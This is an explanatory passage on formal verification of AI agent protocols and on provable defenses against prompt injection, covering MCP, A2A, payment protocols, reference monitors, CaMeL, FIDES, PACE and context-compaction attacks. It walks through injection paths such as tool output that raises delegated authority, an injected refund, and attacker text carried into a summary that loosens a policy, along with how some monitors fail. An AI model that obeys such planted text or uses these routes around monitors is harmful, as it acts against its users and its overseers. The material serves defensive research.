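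In *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0* (2016), Fett, Küsters and Schmitz found four attacks while trying to prove OAuth secure. Their model included detailed browser behavior and all four of OAuth's standard ways to obtain a token. The model also allowed browsers, client applications and identity providers (the services where users log in) to become malicious. In one attack, an identity provider accidentally forwarded a user's password to the client application. In another, an attacker posing as an identity provider could impersonate any user. Ten years later, MCP added an issuer check that protects against this second kind of attack.

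Fett and colleagues designed fixes and proved that the repaired protocol had the properties they had defined, provided implementers also followed recommended security practices. These properties protect honest parties from dishonest ones, but they don't cover what an honest client does with access that a user has properly granted. An agent can misuse that access.

### Payment protocols with an untrusted agent

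*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the agent behaves well. The agent may choose the wrong service, change an amount, repeat a request or misuse a credential. The analysis covers only whether the protocol stays secure, regardless of whether an injection or a mistake caused the behavior.

Researchers used Tamarin to analyze AP2, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, and two protocols that build payment into web requests, x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol. Their 86 test cases reproduced 46 known or calibration cases and revealed 40 new inconsistencies.

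Under a draft for the Machine Payments Protocol, a lost reply can lead a server to count the cost of a request twice, even though each step follows the rules. The server adds the cost to the session's spending before it replies, so if the reply never arrives and the agent tries again, the server may add the cost again. The server can prevent this by storing an identifier for each request with its result and returning the stored result on a retry.

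For each violation, Jiang and colleagues made a small change to the formal model and showed that the property then held. They also checked that normal transactions could still finish, because a protocol that blocks every payment would satisfy most security properties. Of the 13 new problems in x402, five appeared in all three implementations they tested. The remaining eight appeared in only one, because the other two had extra checks or lacked the feature involved.

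A proof of this kind holds even if the agent has been hijacked, which is an advance on the older work. But a bad purchase within the user's limits would still pass, as it would under AP2's own checks.

### Five protocols checked against their own rules

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, studied a wider range of protocols and how they behave in combination. Besides MCP and A2A, they covered the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which gives agents verifiable identities; the Agent Client Protocol, for coding agents; and the now-archived Agent Communication Protocol. Their system, AgentThread, works in four steps.

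1. Researchers collect each protocol's specification, examples and official software.
2. Partly automated tools extract the rules, along with the source of each rule and whether it is mandatory. If a rule is ambiguous, the model includes every reading.
3. AgentThread converts the rules into a TLA+ model, and TLC checks each security property separately.
4. If TLC finds a violation, AgentThread replays it on real software where it can. Otherwise, the researchers look for evidence in the code that a protection is missing.

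The attacker can plant instructions in tool results, web pages and messages from peer agents, and can exaggerate what an agent or tool can do. AgentThread doesn't model how a language model works internally. It lets planted text affect later actions without estimating how often this happens. A model that follows one injection in a million would produce the same counterexample as one that follows them all, so the counterexample shows only that the protocol doesn't prevent the outcome.

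Zheng and colleagues considered 55 combinations of eleven checks and five protocols. They found a weakness in 35 and no weakness in 10, and in the other 10 the check did not apply. All five protocols had weaknesses in credential management, user consent, logging and safe behavior after a failure.

The researchers also ran 80 tests on official software kits and example servers. The paper is inconsistent about how many weaknesses these tests confirmed. Its overview marks 12 as present in both the specification and the software, while its summary of test results lists 20.

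Not all of the 35 findings are breaches of the protocol. Specifications use MUST for requirements and SHOULD for recommendations, and Zheng and colleagues count a failure as a breach only if it violates a MUST.

| What the specification contains | What a failed check means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement (MUST) | A breach of the protocol | MCP servers must sanitize tool outputs, but the official software passed planted instructions through unchanged |
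| A recommendation (SHOULD) | A missing recommended protection | An MCP credential still worked after its session had closed |
| No rule | A gap in the design | An A2A agent could pass on more authority than it had received |

The first example is the clearest breach in the study, but fixing it would be hard. The researchers sent 11 planted texts through three official MCP servers, and all 11 reached the other side. Nobody yet knows how to meet the requirement completely, because a server could filter out known attack phrases but has no reliable way to recognize every sentence that a model might follow. David C considers language models inherently confusable for the same reason.

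### Failures that appear only when protocols meet

Zheng and colleagues studied combinations by joining two protocol models at a time and adding the steps of the connecting software, which they call a bridge. In an agent, the bridge is usually the host. They wrote 43 security obligations for eight pairings, and TLC found violations of 30 of them.

| Pairing | Obligations | Violated | Example of a violation |
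|---|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | 9 | 7 | Tool output leads to more authority than was granted |
| MCP and MCP | 7 | 5 | Text from one server steers the use of another |
| MCP and Agent Communication Protocol | 4 | 3 | An action bypasses consent |
| A2A and Agent Communication Protocol | 5 | 3 | The protocols treat authority differently |
| A2A and A2A | 4 | 2 | Authority grows as agents delegate |
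| MCP and Agent Client Protocol | 6 | 4 | Planted text leads to a local action |
| ANP and MCP | 4 | 3 | A verified party delivers harmful text |
| ANP and A2A | 4 | 3 | A verified agent delegates too much authority |

The researchers chose these obligations to expose dangers at the boundary, so 30 out of 43 isn't an estimate of the share of deployed systems that are unsafe. The pairing of two MCP servers corresponds to Snyk's demonstration, in which a web page led an agent to read a local file.

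The violation for MCP and A2A has four steps.

1. An MCP tool returns text from an attacker, and nothing removes it.
2. The bridge passes the text into the work of an A2A agent.
3. Under the influence of the text, the bridge gives another agent more authority than that agent's original grant allowed.
4. Each protocol's log covers only its own side, so no complete record connects the extra authority to the text.

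This run requires combining the two models, because the MCP model has no delegation and the A2A model has no tool output to start the chain. Tests confirmed the weakness in each protocol separately, but the combined run has been shown only in the model. The researchers tested combined software only for two MCP servers and for MCP with the Agent Client Protocol.

The attenuation rule described earlier would remove this counterexample, though not the injected refund.

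ANP has the strongest built-in protections of the five protocols, including cryptographic identities and end-to-end encryption. But when the researchers combined it with MCP, a planted instruction could still arrive from a verified party through the encrypted channel. When they combined it with A2A, verifying an agent's identity did not limit the authority that the agent passed on.

Zheng and colleagues also recorded who was responsible for each protection in four of the protocols, leaving out the archived one. ANP's identity check was the only security-relevant protection that a specification assigned to someone and the official software enforced. They found 32 gaps in responsibility. In 18, the specification named a responsible party but the software had no mechanism to provide the protection.

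No protocol assigned responsibility for what happens at the bridge. This may be slightly too strong for MCP, whose architecture makes the host responsible for security policies in general. But that general duty doesn't give the host's developer a specific rule to implement, such as a ban on using text from one server to authorize an action through another.

### Eleven weaknesses that need no broken rules

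A specification can also allow attacks by a party that follows every rule. Lotfi and colleagues used a system called A2ABreak to search for such attacks in version 1.0 of A2A. Their attacker has valid credentials and obeys every requirement and recommendation. All parties also use the optional protections, such as signed agent cards, so disabled protections can't explain the results.

A2ABreak uses language models to turn the specification into 929 structured statements, which it checks against the original text. It takes the 283 statements that describe states or changes of state, removes duplicates, and combines the rest into a map of the protocol with 37 states and 76 transitions. It then looks for sensitive transitions that lack a check and tries to rule out each suspected weakness by finding a rule that prevents it.

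This process and a manual review produced 11 weaknesses. The researchers describe three in detail.

- Conversation contexts have no owner. A context is the shared history of a conversation, which may span several tasks. A2A ties each task to the client that created it, but it has no such rule for contexts. A client that knows the identifier of another client's context can start a task there, receive answers based on the other client's history, and leave misleading messages behind.
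- A2A loses the original user's identity between agents, as described earlier. A dishonest agent in the middle can therefore also keep the credentials that a user supplies and use them later.
- Agents describe their own skills. Even with a signed card, a rogue agent can claim expertise it doesn't have, receive confidential work and return invented results.

A2A gives no advice on contexts equivalent to MCP's advice on handles, although a careful developer can still add the permission check. The other eight weaknesses include status updates that continue after a client loses access and delegations that loop without finishing.

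The system suggested 17 possible weaknesses in A2A and rejected one itself. The researchers reviewed the other 16, confirmed 11, found one duplicate and rejected four because existing rules prevented them. Excluding the duplicate, the system's precision was 11 out of 15, or 73.3 percent. The paper also reports a combined accuracy score (F1) of 84.6 percent, which implies that the system missed none of the confirmed weaknesses. But these all came from its own suggestions, so the score doesn't measure how many weaknesses it overlooked.

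For comparison, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification and asked it to find attacks without building a map first. It suggested nine in two runs, and all nine failed the same checks, mostly because the model had missed rules that prevented them. Newer models might do better, but the result supports checking a model's security findings against the exact rules before acting on them.

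Lotfi and colleagues reported the problems with contexts and lost identity to A2A's maintainers and proposed fixes. The protocol's steering committee responded and is working with them on changes to the specification. The researchers also built separate formal models of the three weaknesses described above. Each model produced a violation under A2A's existing protections, and none did after they added their proposed fix. The evidence for the other eight weaknesses comes from the map and the manual review.

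### What a result about a model certifies

Tamarin and TLC can check whether a property holds in a model, but not whether the model describes the protocol correctly. Jiang and colleagues state this limit and rely on people to compare each model with its sources. Cremers and colleagues published a copy of the TLS specification with notes showing how they had modeled each part and what they had left out, so that others could check the model against the specification.

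Automation makes formal models cheaper to build but increases the need for such checks. A full run of A2ABreak costs about $41 in language-model fees, whereas an earlier project on mobile phone protocols took around 2,800 hours of expert labeling. When Lotfi and colleagues tested their method on 14 protocols with known answers, it recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions. If it missed transitions in A2A at a similar rate, it could have missed weaknesses that depend on them.

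*MASTA* (2026) describes a group of language-model agents that write complete Tamarin models from ordinary text. One agent reads Tamarin's results and sends problems back to the others for correction. This can catch a model that doesn't run, but it is less likely to catch one that runs but leaves out a rule, because the original specification is not part of Tamarin's input.

A result also applies only to the version analyzed. *Automated Analysis and Verification of TLS 1.3* (2016) reported that draft 10 of TLS 1.3 met its authentication goals. By draft 21, the protocol had changed so much that Cremers and colleagues considered it effectively a different one and built a substantially new model. Agent protocols may become outdated even faster. AgentThread examined MCP while it still had sessions, which the July 2026 revision removed, so its finding about credentials that outlive a session would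 need to be restated. Its A2A tests used version 0.3.25 of the software kit, and *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes changes to the message format that affect every program written for the older version.

The search bounds matter mainly for the checks that passed. AgentThread explored at most 12 operations, and its model of MCP with A2A had two sessions, three agents and eight messages. The violations appeared within those limits, but a search this small can't establish that the 13 obligations without a violation would hold in a system with hundreds of agents.

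Even a correct proof about a protocol doesn't cover the software that implements it. Arquint and colleagues narrowed this gap for an Amazon Web Services program of more than 100,000 lines. They proved in detail that the roughly 1 percent of the code that ran the protocol matched a verified Tamarin model, and used automatic checks to show that the rest couldn't undermine it. This took less than three person-months. The same method could work for an agent's host, since it is ordinary software. It would guarantee that the host sends a request properly, but not that the model chose a sensible one.

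### Which weaknesses a better specification would remove

A specification can remove a weakness by adding the missing rule, if software can check that rule against facts it already has. Many of the weaknesses found are of this kind. The table lists some repairs that the researchers propose or that follow from their findings, each with a harm that would still be possible afterward.

| Weakness | New rule | Harm that remains |
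|---|---|---|
| Contexts without owners | Only the owner and clients it has authorized may use a context | An authorized client adds misleading text |
| Identity lost in delegation | Each request carries a signed record of the originator and the chain of agents | An injection misleads an agent named in the record |
| Authority that grows | Agents may only pass on authority they have | An agent misuses authority it properly received |
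| Unverified skills | A trusted third party vouches for each skill | A skilled agent does dishonest work |
| Double counting after a lost reply | A retry returns the stored result | The agent makes a bad purchase once |

These rules are worth adding, and none of them requires better language models. A signed record of the originator would help a user refuse a suspicious request for credentials, and limits on delegation would contain the damage after an injection.

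Harmful content is different because the missing protection requires judging what the content means. MCP already requires servers to sanitize tool outputs, and stronger wording would not help a developer identify which sentence in a customer's email will mislead a model.

The failures between protocols fall partly into each group. A specification can require the bridge to preserve limits on authority and keep a complete log, and software can check both. The specification could also forbid untrusted text from authorizing a sensitive action, but strict enforcement, like full provenance tracking, would stop A from requesting any refund after reading a customer's email.

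## What can be proved when the model is not trusted

Nobody has proved that any language model will ignore every planted instruction. Several research groups therefore assume that an attacker may have chosen the model's output, and prove that the code around the model limits what that output can do.

### The form of the theorem

The confining code is a reference monitor, which checks every action against a policy before the action takes effect. James Anderson described the idea in a 1972 report for the US Air Force. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) lists three requirements for a reference monitor: every action passes through it, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough to verify.

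Let M stand for any behavior of the model, h for the record of actions so far, and P(h) for the actions that the policy permits after that record. The theorem then has this form:

∀ M, ∀ run of the agent with M, ∀ action a that takes effect after h: a ∈ P(h)

The policy needs the record because some rules depend on what has already happened. For example, a limit of one refund per order allows a request the first time and forbids it the second.

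The usual proof is by induction on the number of actions, as in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026). The system starts in a safe state. If it is safe after k actions, it is also safe after k + 1, because the monitor runs an action only if the resulting state is safe. The proof doesn't depend on how the model chooses the actions it proposes, so it holds even if the model has been hijacked.

The proof does depend on other components, which form its trusted computing base.

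- The monitor's code and the policy must be correct.
- The model must have no route to a tool that bypasses the monitor.
- Each tool must do what the monitor checked and nothing more.
- Any facts the monitor consults, such as a ledger, must be right.

A proof checker covers only part of this list. Lean can't confirm that the definitions fit a deployed system, and Tamarin has the same limit with its protocol models. One example, from *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026), is whether the monitor's hooks in the operating system catch every action.

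### A bound on the refund loss

In the refund example, B's check of the approval is a small reference monitor. If B's code is correct, the shop overpays by at most $160, whatever A does. Over 50 such approvals, each for an order on which the shop owes $40, it overpays by at most 50 × $160 = $8,000.

The bound holds even if an attacker writes every message A sends. The monitor still doesn't detect the $120 request, but the shop knows the most it can lose and can decide whether to accept that risk.

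The monitor can lower the bound by keeping a running total of payments. Suppose the shop owes $2,000 on the 50 orders, and the monitor stops paying once the total reaches $2,500. A could then overpay by at most $1,980, if it paid $200 on each of twelve orders and $100 on a thirteenth. The other 37 customers would get nothing, which the policy permits because it limits payments but doesn't require any.

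### Policies on tool calls

An approval for one order is easy to write, but a general assistant needs a different policy for each request. Progent, a system from 2025, uses a language model to write these policies. The model reads the user's request and lists the permitted tools, with limits on their arguments. Ordinary code then checks each call against the list. If a user asks what they spent in March, the list should permit reading transactions but not making transfers.

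Progent guarantees that only calls on its current list can run, but it assumes that the list is right. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defenses against prompt injection, Progent's policy model also updates the list at each step, so text that the agent reads may influence what the list permits.

The Progent paper reports that the defense cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. But when Narisetty and colleagues ran Progent with a weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, the agent completed 27 percent of its tasks under attack, compared with 45 percent without the defense, and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

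A person can write the policy instead, but *Tether* (2026) describes this as tedious and error-prone, and proposes checking the policy. The user states an invariant, such as "no order receives two refunds". A language model then tries to prove in Lean that the policy preserves the invariant over action sequences of any length, or to find a sequence that breaks it. Lean checks the proof, so a mistake by the model can't produce a false guarantee, but the user still has to think of the invariant.

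### Planning without reading

Policies on calls restrict what a misled model can do. Another approach keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the calls. In CaMeL, one model writes the program of tool calls, and another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. CaMeL also tags each value with where it came from and who may read it, and its interpreter checks these tags before each call.

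*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a similar system built at Microsoft. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and as public or secret, and gives the planning model's context the most restrictive label of anything in it. A consequential tool call can run only if the labels satisfy a policy. If FIDES used only these labels, reading one untrusted email would block every later payment, as it would under full provenance tracking.

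FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable. The planning model can pass the variable's name to a tool but does not see the contents. If the plan depends on the contents, a model without tools reads them and returns an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. A policy can then accept a yes-or-no answer based on an untrusted email where it would reject free text.

This design could stop the $120 refund in much the same way as the small ledger program described earlier. A's planning model would request only a check on whether the email reports damaged goods, so the email could not supply an amount.

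The tradeoff depends on how much the plan must vary with the data. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of calls solves it whatever the data contains. Forwarding today's report is data-independent, but completing everything on a to-do list isn't, because the list determines which tools the agent needs.

FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when its policies were on. It completed 8 percent more tasks than a basic planner under the same kind of policy enforcement with GPT-4o, and 16 percent more with o1. With the policies off, its extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3 percent. The CaMeL paper reported that its system completed 77 percent of tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens.

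The guarantee in FIDES covers data that an agent copies into a call. Like the limited tracking in the 2016 calculus, it does not cover data that only influences which of two permitted calls the agent makes. *L3M* (2026) reports that another system, LLMbda, has a Lean proof of noninterference, a stricter guarantee, and runs the verified interpreter itself as the agent's host.

### Checking origin and authority together

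*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) works with agents whose planning model reads untrusted text. It places two checks immediately before each tool runs.

1. The host freezes the proposed call and traces each argument to its source where it can.
2. It adds the call to a graph of how data has moved through the session. If a path leads from secret or untrusted data to an unsafe effect, PACE finds the cheapest way to cut the path, often by blocking the call.
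3. It also works out the call's concrete effects and checks each one against permissions derived from the user's authenticated request.

If both checks pass and the host carries out the resulting decision exactly, no recorded path connects such data to an unsafe effect, and the user has authorized every declared effect. The guarantee covers only recorded paths and declared effects. The host may lose track of a secret that the model paraphrases, and it can't check an effect that a tool hides. Li and colleagues state that PACE does not establish noninterference.

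The experiments also used a looser version than the one the main proofs describe. The tested version can restore a call that the path check blocked if the permission check approves it, and it can repair a call without checking it again. In the refund example, the path check might block a $120 payment because the number came from the email. The tested version could then restore the payment because the approval covers any amount up to $200.

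Li and colleagues compared PACE with earlier defenses on current models. The table shows their AgentDojo results, first the success rate of the most effective group of attacks, then the share of tasks completed.

| Model | No defense | CaMeL | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48% / 63% | 0.3% / 35% | 0% / 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% / 76% | 28% / 60% | 5% / 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% / 74% | 36% / 57% | 8% / 72% |

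CaMeL's designers had found no successful attacks within their threat model, so some of the successful attacks here may be of kinds that CaMeL doesn't try to stop. Li and colleagues also set up the competing systems themselves. On WASP, a test with web pages, attacks succeeded more often with FIDES than with no defense. Label checks can only block calls, so the increase is probably due to how they adapted FIDES to web browsing.

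The comparison suggests that older estimates of how much these defenses reduce task completion don't carry over to harder tasks. On AgentDyn, a more open-ended benchmark, CaMeL completed at most 4 percent of tasks, while undefended agents completed 63 to 75 percent. PACE reduced task completion by less than three points on every full benchmark. But on a smaller set of AgentDyn cases, which Li and colleagues used to test PACE's components, it completed 33 percent, compared with 67 percent for the undefended agent.

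### Attackers who know the defense

A benchmark with a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of how well a defense works against an attacker who studies it first. Such attackers have broken many defenses that rely on recognizing injections or on training models to resist them. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested whether Progent would do better.

Over three runs with Qwen2.5-7B, standard attacks succeeded 25.8 percent of the time without a defense and 4.2 percent with Progent. An attack designed for Progent succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that their changes made the attack less persuasive to the agent, so the low figure may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defense. They tried only one attack design on one small model. On office tasks, none of the standard or adapted attacks succeeded even without Progent.

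Li and colleagues ran an automated search for attacks against PACE. It succeeded on 21 of 30 targets without the defense and on none with it, though the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate with the defense extends to 11.4 percent. All 30 targets required an action the user had not authorized. Narisetty and colleagues also have not tested attacks that use only authorized actions, which they name as the next step. The $120 refund is such an attack, so neither result shows how often one like it would succeed.

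### Why noninterference is too strong

A proof can cover attacks that no benchmark contains, but it requires a definition of security for an agent that is supposed to act on other people's emails. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) addresses this problem for leaks of the user's data.

Noninterference requires that nothing the attacker sees depends on the user's private data. An assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times violates noninterference while doing its job, because its replies depend on the user's calendar. A developer could list permitted disclosures as exceptions, but would need a new list for each task.

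Calling an agent insecure whenever it obeys an injection would also be too strict. If an attacker emails the assistant an instruction to send the calendar and it complies, the attacker learns only what an ordinary meeting request would have revealed.

Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both follow the same plan under the same monitor, but the reference agent's model never obeys untrusted content, although it still reads that content as data. A leak is a pair of runs in which the attacker sends the same content and sees different results because the user's data differs. Write D(r) for the user's data in run r. The agent is relatively secure if

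for every leak (r₁, r₂) of the agent, the reference agent has a leak (v₁, v₂) with D(v₁) = D(r₁) and D(v₂) = D(r₂)

The attacker may send the reference agent a different email from the one it sent the real agent. The calendar reply therefore passes the test, because a genuine meeting request would make the reference agent reveal the same calendar. If the assistant also holds a password-reset code and an injection makes it send the code, the assistant fails the test, because no email makes the reference agent send it.

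Developers can therefore study disclosure without considering injections. If the reference agent never reveals more than the calendar, neither does any relatively secure agent with the same plan and monitor.

Dongol points out a weakness in the basic definition. Suppose the plan lets an outsider guess a secret number and answers only yes or no. An injection that makes the agent send the whole number still satisfies the definition, because for any two numbers there is a guess that gets a different answer for each. A stricter version rules this out by requiring that the reference agent's inputs not depend on the secret.

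### Revoking tools at the first untrusted read

Dongol's main theorem is that every plan is relatively secure if, when the agent first reads untrusted content, a monitor permanently revokes every tool that an injection can call. This holds no matter which passages the model treats as instructions.

The proof compares the two agents step by step. They differ only when the real agent makes an injected call. By then the monitor has revoked the tool, so it refuses the call and the attacker sees nothing. The reference agent waits during that step, and both then continue with the plan. Every run of the real agent therefore matches a reference run in which the attacker sees the same messages.

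The theorem depends on several assumptions about the agent and the injections.

- A trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads untrusted content, and ordinary code carries it out. This excludes the common design in which the model chooses each call as it goes.
- Each injection produces a single call. An injection that runs several steps could overwrite a value that the plan later sends. The result still holds for such injections if a sandbox discards their changes and the monitor also refuses their attempts to read.
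- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. It doesn't decide when to obey by looking at a secret or at the monitor's responses.
- The attacker sees the content and order of messages, but not their timing or the refused calls.
- The attacker can't write to sources the agent trusts. A calendar that accepts invitations from strangers isn't a trusted source.

The monitor also refuses the plan's own calls to a revoked tool, so A could not request any refund after opening the customer's email. This loss doesn't violate the definition, because the reference agent has the same monitor and loses the tool too. A monitor that refuses every call would also satisfy it, so developers have to test separately whether the agent still completes its work.

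An agent that handles a queue of customers needs its tools restored before it serves the next one. Dongol proves that restoring them is unsafe while the previous customer's email is still in the model's context, but safe if each customer gets a new session that retains nothing from the last one, provided the model doesn't obey injections forever.

### Designs proved and refuted

Dongol proved or refuted relative security for 25 small agents in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Claude models helped write the proofs, and Isabelle checked every one. The proofs and the rest of the theory total about 31,600 lines. The table gives the results for some of the designs.

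| Design | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the sending tool before the first untrusted read | Proved | Every injected message comes too late |
| Lock it after the read | Refuted | An injected message can go out before the lock |
| Allow one message, which the plan sends before reading | Proved for injected messages | Nothing is left for the injection to use |
| Allow one message, which the plan sends after reading | Refuted | The injection can use it first |
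| A person approves the next use of a tool | Refuted | An injected call can use the approval |
| A person approves the exact message | Proved for content, refuted for timing | Only the approved text goes out, but an injection can affect when |
| Mark untrusted text and tell the model not to obey it | Refuted | A worst-case model ignores the marks |
| A separate reading model, without labels | Refuted | It can copy a secret into its answer |
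| A separate reading model, with labels like CaMeL's | Proved if refusals are hidden | The monitor also blocks the honest reply |
| The same labels, but the answer decides which of two messages to send | Refuted | The choice reveals part of the secret |

These are models of single mechanisms, not of the products that use them. For example, the last row doesn't cover CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks influence through choices. According to Dongol, CaMeL has a security argument but no proof.

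The results on approval support tying a supervisor's consent to an exact call. The results on locks show that a correct check can fail because it comes one step too late.

### Extra actions and altered amounts

These results concern leaks, but the injected refund takes money without revealing anything. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) extends the comparison to actions. An agent has relative integrity if, whenever something other than its trusted inputs changes its actions, the reference agent could have taken the same actions given the same trusted inputs.

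Dongol's example is an agent that must pay an invoice received by email. An injection that redirects the payment to Mallory passes the test, because the reference agent would also pay Mallory if the invoice named her. An injection that adds a second payment of £1,000 fails, because the reference agent never pays twice, whatever the invoice says. An injection that deletes the email also fails, because deleting the email is never part of the task.

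The plan determines whether the $120 refund passes the test. If the plan is to refund what the customer asks for, the reference agent would pay $120 to anyone who asked for it, so the injected request has relative integrity. If the plan takes the amount from the ledger, the reference agent always requests $40, so the injected request fails. Under relative integrity, the first case is a fault in the plan, so the shop has to fix the plan.

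An agent could pass both tests because one pair of reference runs matches its leak and a different run matches its actions. Dongol's strictest property, relative robustness, requires the same runs to match both the leak and the actions. The theorem on revoking tools also holds for this property and for relative integrity.

### Authorization after the context is compressed

All these methods assume that the monitor knows what the user asked for. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports that defenses outside the model were the most robust in AutoDojo's tests, but finds that some of these defenses can lose track of the user's request in a long session.

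When a conversation nears the model's length limit, the host has a model summarize the earlier turns and continues from the summary. In the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, the summary entered the conversation as a user message in all 1,108 automatic compressions that the researchers recorded. Progent takes the latest user message as the request, so after compression it may write its policy from a summary that includes an attacker's text.

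Progent normally writes one policy per session, which would avoid this problem. But with a fixed policy, agents completed the second of two tasks in 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 when Progent wrote a new policy for each request. Fei and colleagues therefore tested Progent with per-request policies.

In one test, the user had named the account for a rent payment, and a notice from an attacker presented a different account as ordinary data. Policies written from the summary permitted the attacker's account in 91 percent of cases with one policy-writing model and 59 percent with another, while policies written from the user's own words never permitted it. In a separate test with a small summarizing model, Progent had blocked the attacks before compression, but they succeeded afterward in 31 of 100 cases, about the same as the 33 without any defense.

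A better summary can't fully solve this. Suppose a policy writer sees only text, with no reliable record of who wrote which part. Let p be the probability that its policy permits a value from a genuine record, and q the probability that it permits a value from a forged one. Fei and colleagues prove that

p − q ≤ TV

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how well any test could tell the genuine text from the forged text. If the attacker copies the format and typical values of genuine records exactly, TV is zero. A policy writer that accepts 90 percent of genuine values then accepts 90 percent of forged ones. Summarizing models often flagged injected orders, which look out of place, but rarely flagged false data.

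In the researchers' repair, the agent reads the summary after compression, while the policy writer receives the user's original messages. The host attaches a keyed code and a number to each user message when it arrives. Software first uses these to check that the messages are unaltered, complete and in order, and permits no calls if the check fails. An attacker who tampers with the messages may be able to block the agent but can't influence its policy. In 40 attacked sessions with this repair, no attacker's action succeeded.

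In the refund example, a supervisor might tell A to refund whatever the shop owes. A later summary could mention an outstanding refund of $120, a figure taken from the email, and Progent might permit that amount. With the repair, Progent would read only the supervisor's words, which don't include an amount, so the amount would still have to come from the ledger.

### Facts known only with some probability

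A monitor can look up an account number but may only be able to estimate whether a file contains personal data. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) extends monitors to handle such estimates. The usual method turns each estimate into a yes or no, which can hide a risk that builds up over several steps. With a 50 percent threshold, two messages with a 45 and a 25 percent chance of being confidential would both be treated as not confidential, although the chance that at least one is confidential could be as high as 70 percent.

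The method calculates the highest possible probability of a violation, given the estimates. In the paper's example, an agent removes sensitive data from file a, combines the result with file b and sends the combined data to an outside company. File a is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file b with probability 0.2, and the removal tool fails with probability 0.1.

If these events are independent, sensitive data survives from file a with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The chance that the combined file is sensitive is then 0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272. But the tool may fail on exactly the kind of data that file a contains, so the probability for file a could be as high as 0.1. If sensitive data never survives from file a when file b is sensitive, the chance for the combined file is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor that blocks any transfer with a risk of 30 percent or more would allow this one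 under the first calculation and block it under the second.

The exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of facts, so the researchers use a faster approximation that they prove never underestimates the risk. The monitor may block some safe actions as a result, but the approximation can't make it allow a transfer whose true worst-case risk is above the limit.

The proof assumes that attackers can't change how often the tools fail. This assumption is reasonable for a tool that processes only the company's own files, but it would be hard to defend for a classifier that estimates whether a customer's email contains an injection, because an attacker can rewrite the email until the classifier misses the injection.

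## What testing and attestation show about the model itself

Proofs about the code around a model can establish limits on what agent A can do, but not how often it will ask for $120 when the shop owes $40. Nobody can prove that it never will, partly because the required behavior has no formal definition and partly because the available methods can prove only narrow facts about neural networks. An operator has to rely on weaker evidence, such as hardware checks of which model is running and tests of how often it fails.

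### Why there is no specification to prove

A proof needs a property that is either true or false of each run. For a model's conduct, the natural candidate is "follow only legitimate instructions". If x is everything the model reads and f(x) is what it then does, the property would be

∀ x: Legitimate(x, f(x))

"Legitimate" is hard to define. The sentence "please send it to my new address" may be an ordinary request in one email and an attack in another, depending on who wrote it and what the user wanted done with emails. A user may also tell an agent to do whatever the customer asks "within reason", which makes some of the requests in an email legitimate up to a limit nobody has stated. A formal definition would have to settle such cases for every possible text, and a program that could apply it would already be a perfect injection detector.

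Neither the idealized function used by Siu and colleagues nor Dongol's imaginary reference agent provides a test that someone could run on a model's weights, the numbers set during training.

Developers can exactly specify some parts of good conduct, such as matching the ledger, but ordinary code can already enforce them. A proof about the model would be most useful for the conduct that nobody knows how to specify.

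### What neural-network verification proves

Neural-network verification proves statements of the form "for every input in set X, the output is in set Y". Suppose a tiny network suggests a credit for late deliveries. It takes the number of days late, x, from 0 to 50, and computes

u = max(0, x), v = max(0, x − 10), credit = u − v

The goal is to prove that the credit never exceeds $10. A quick method tracks the range of each unit separately. Since u is at most 50 and v is at least 0, this method bounds the credit at $50, which is correct but too loose to prove the property. An exact method splits the problem at x = 10. Below that point v is zero and the credit is x dollars, and above it the credit is x − (x − 10) = $10, so the property holds in both cases.

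Each unit of this kind can double the number of cases, so 300 undecided units could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known exact method may take exponential time in the worst case. They still verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each. Later tools handle larger networks, often to show that small changes to an image's pixels don't change the label the network assigns, but most published proofs still cover networks far smaller than a leading language model.

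A faster verifier wouldn't make X and Y easier to define. For text, X might contain every version of a sentence made by replacing some words with listed synonyms. If an attacker adds a paragraph to the email, the result is outside that set. A vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces allows 10⁵⁰⁰ passages of only 100 pieces. Even if a verifier could cover them all, someone would still need to define Y.

### Hardware evidence of which model is running

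Remote attestation lets a machine prove to another party what software it has loaded. It depends on a security chip, or a protected part of the processor, that holds a signing key no program can read.

1. As each component loads, the machine computes its hash and combines it with a running value: r_new = H(r_old ‖ H(component)). The symbol ‖ means that one value follows the other.
2. B sends the machine a new random number.
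3. The chip signs the running value together with B's number, so that nobody can replay an old answer.
4. B checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the value with the one it expects for the approved host and weights.

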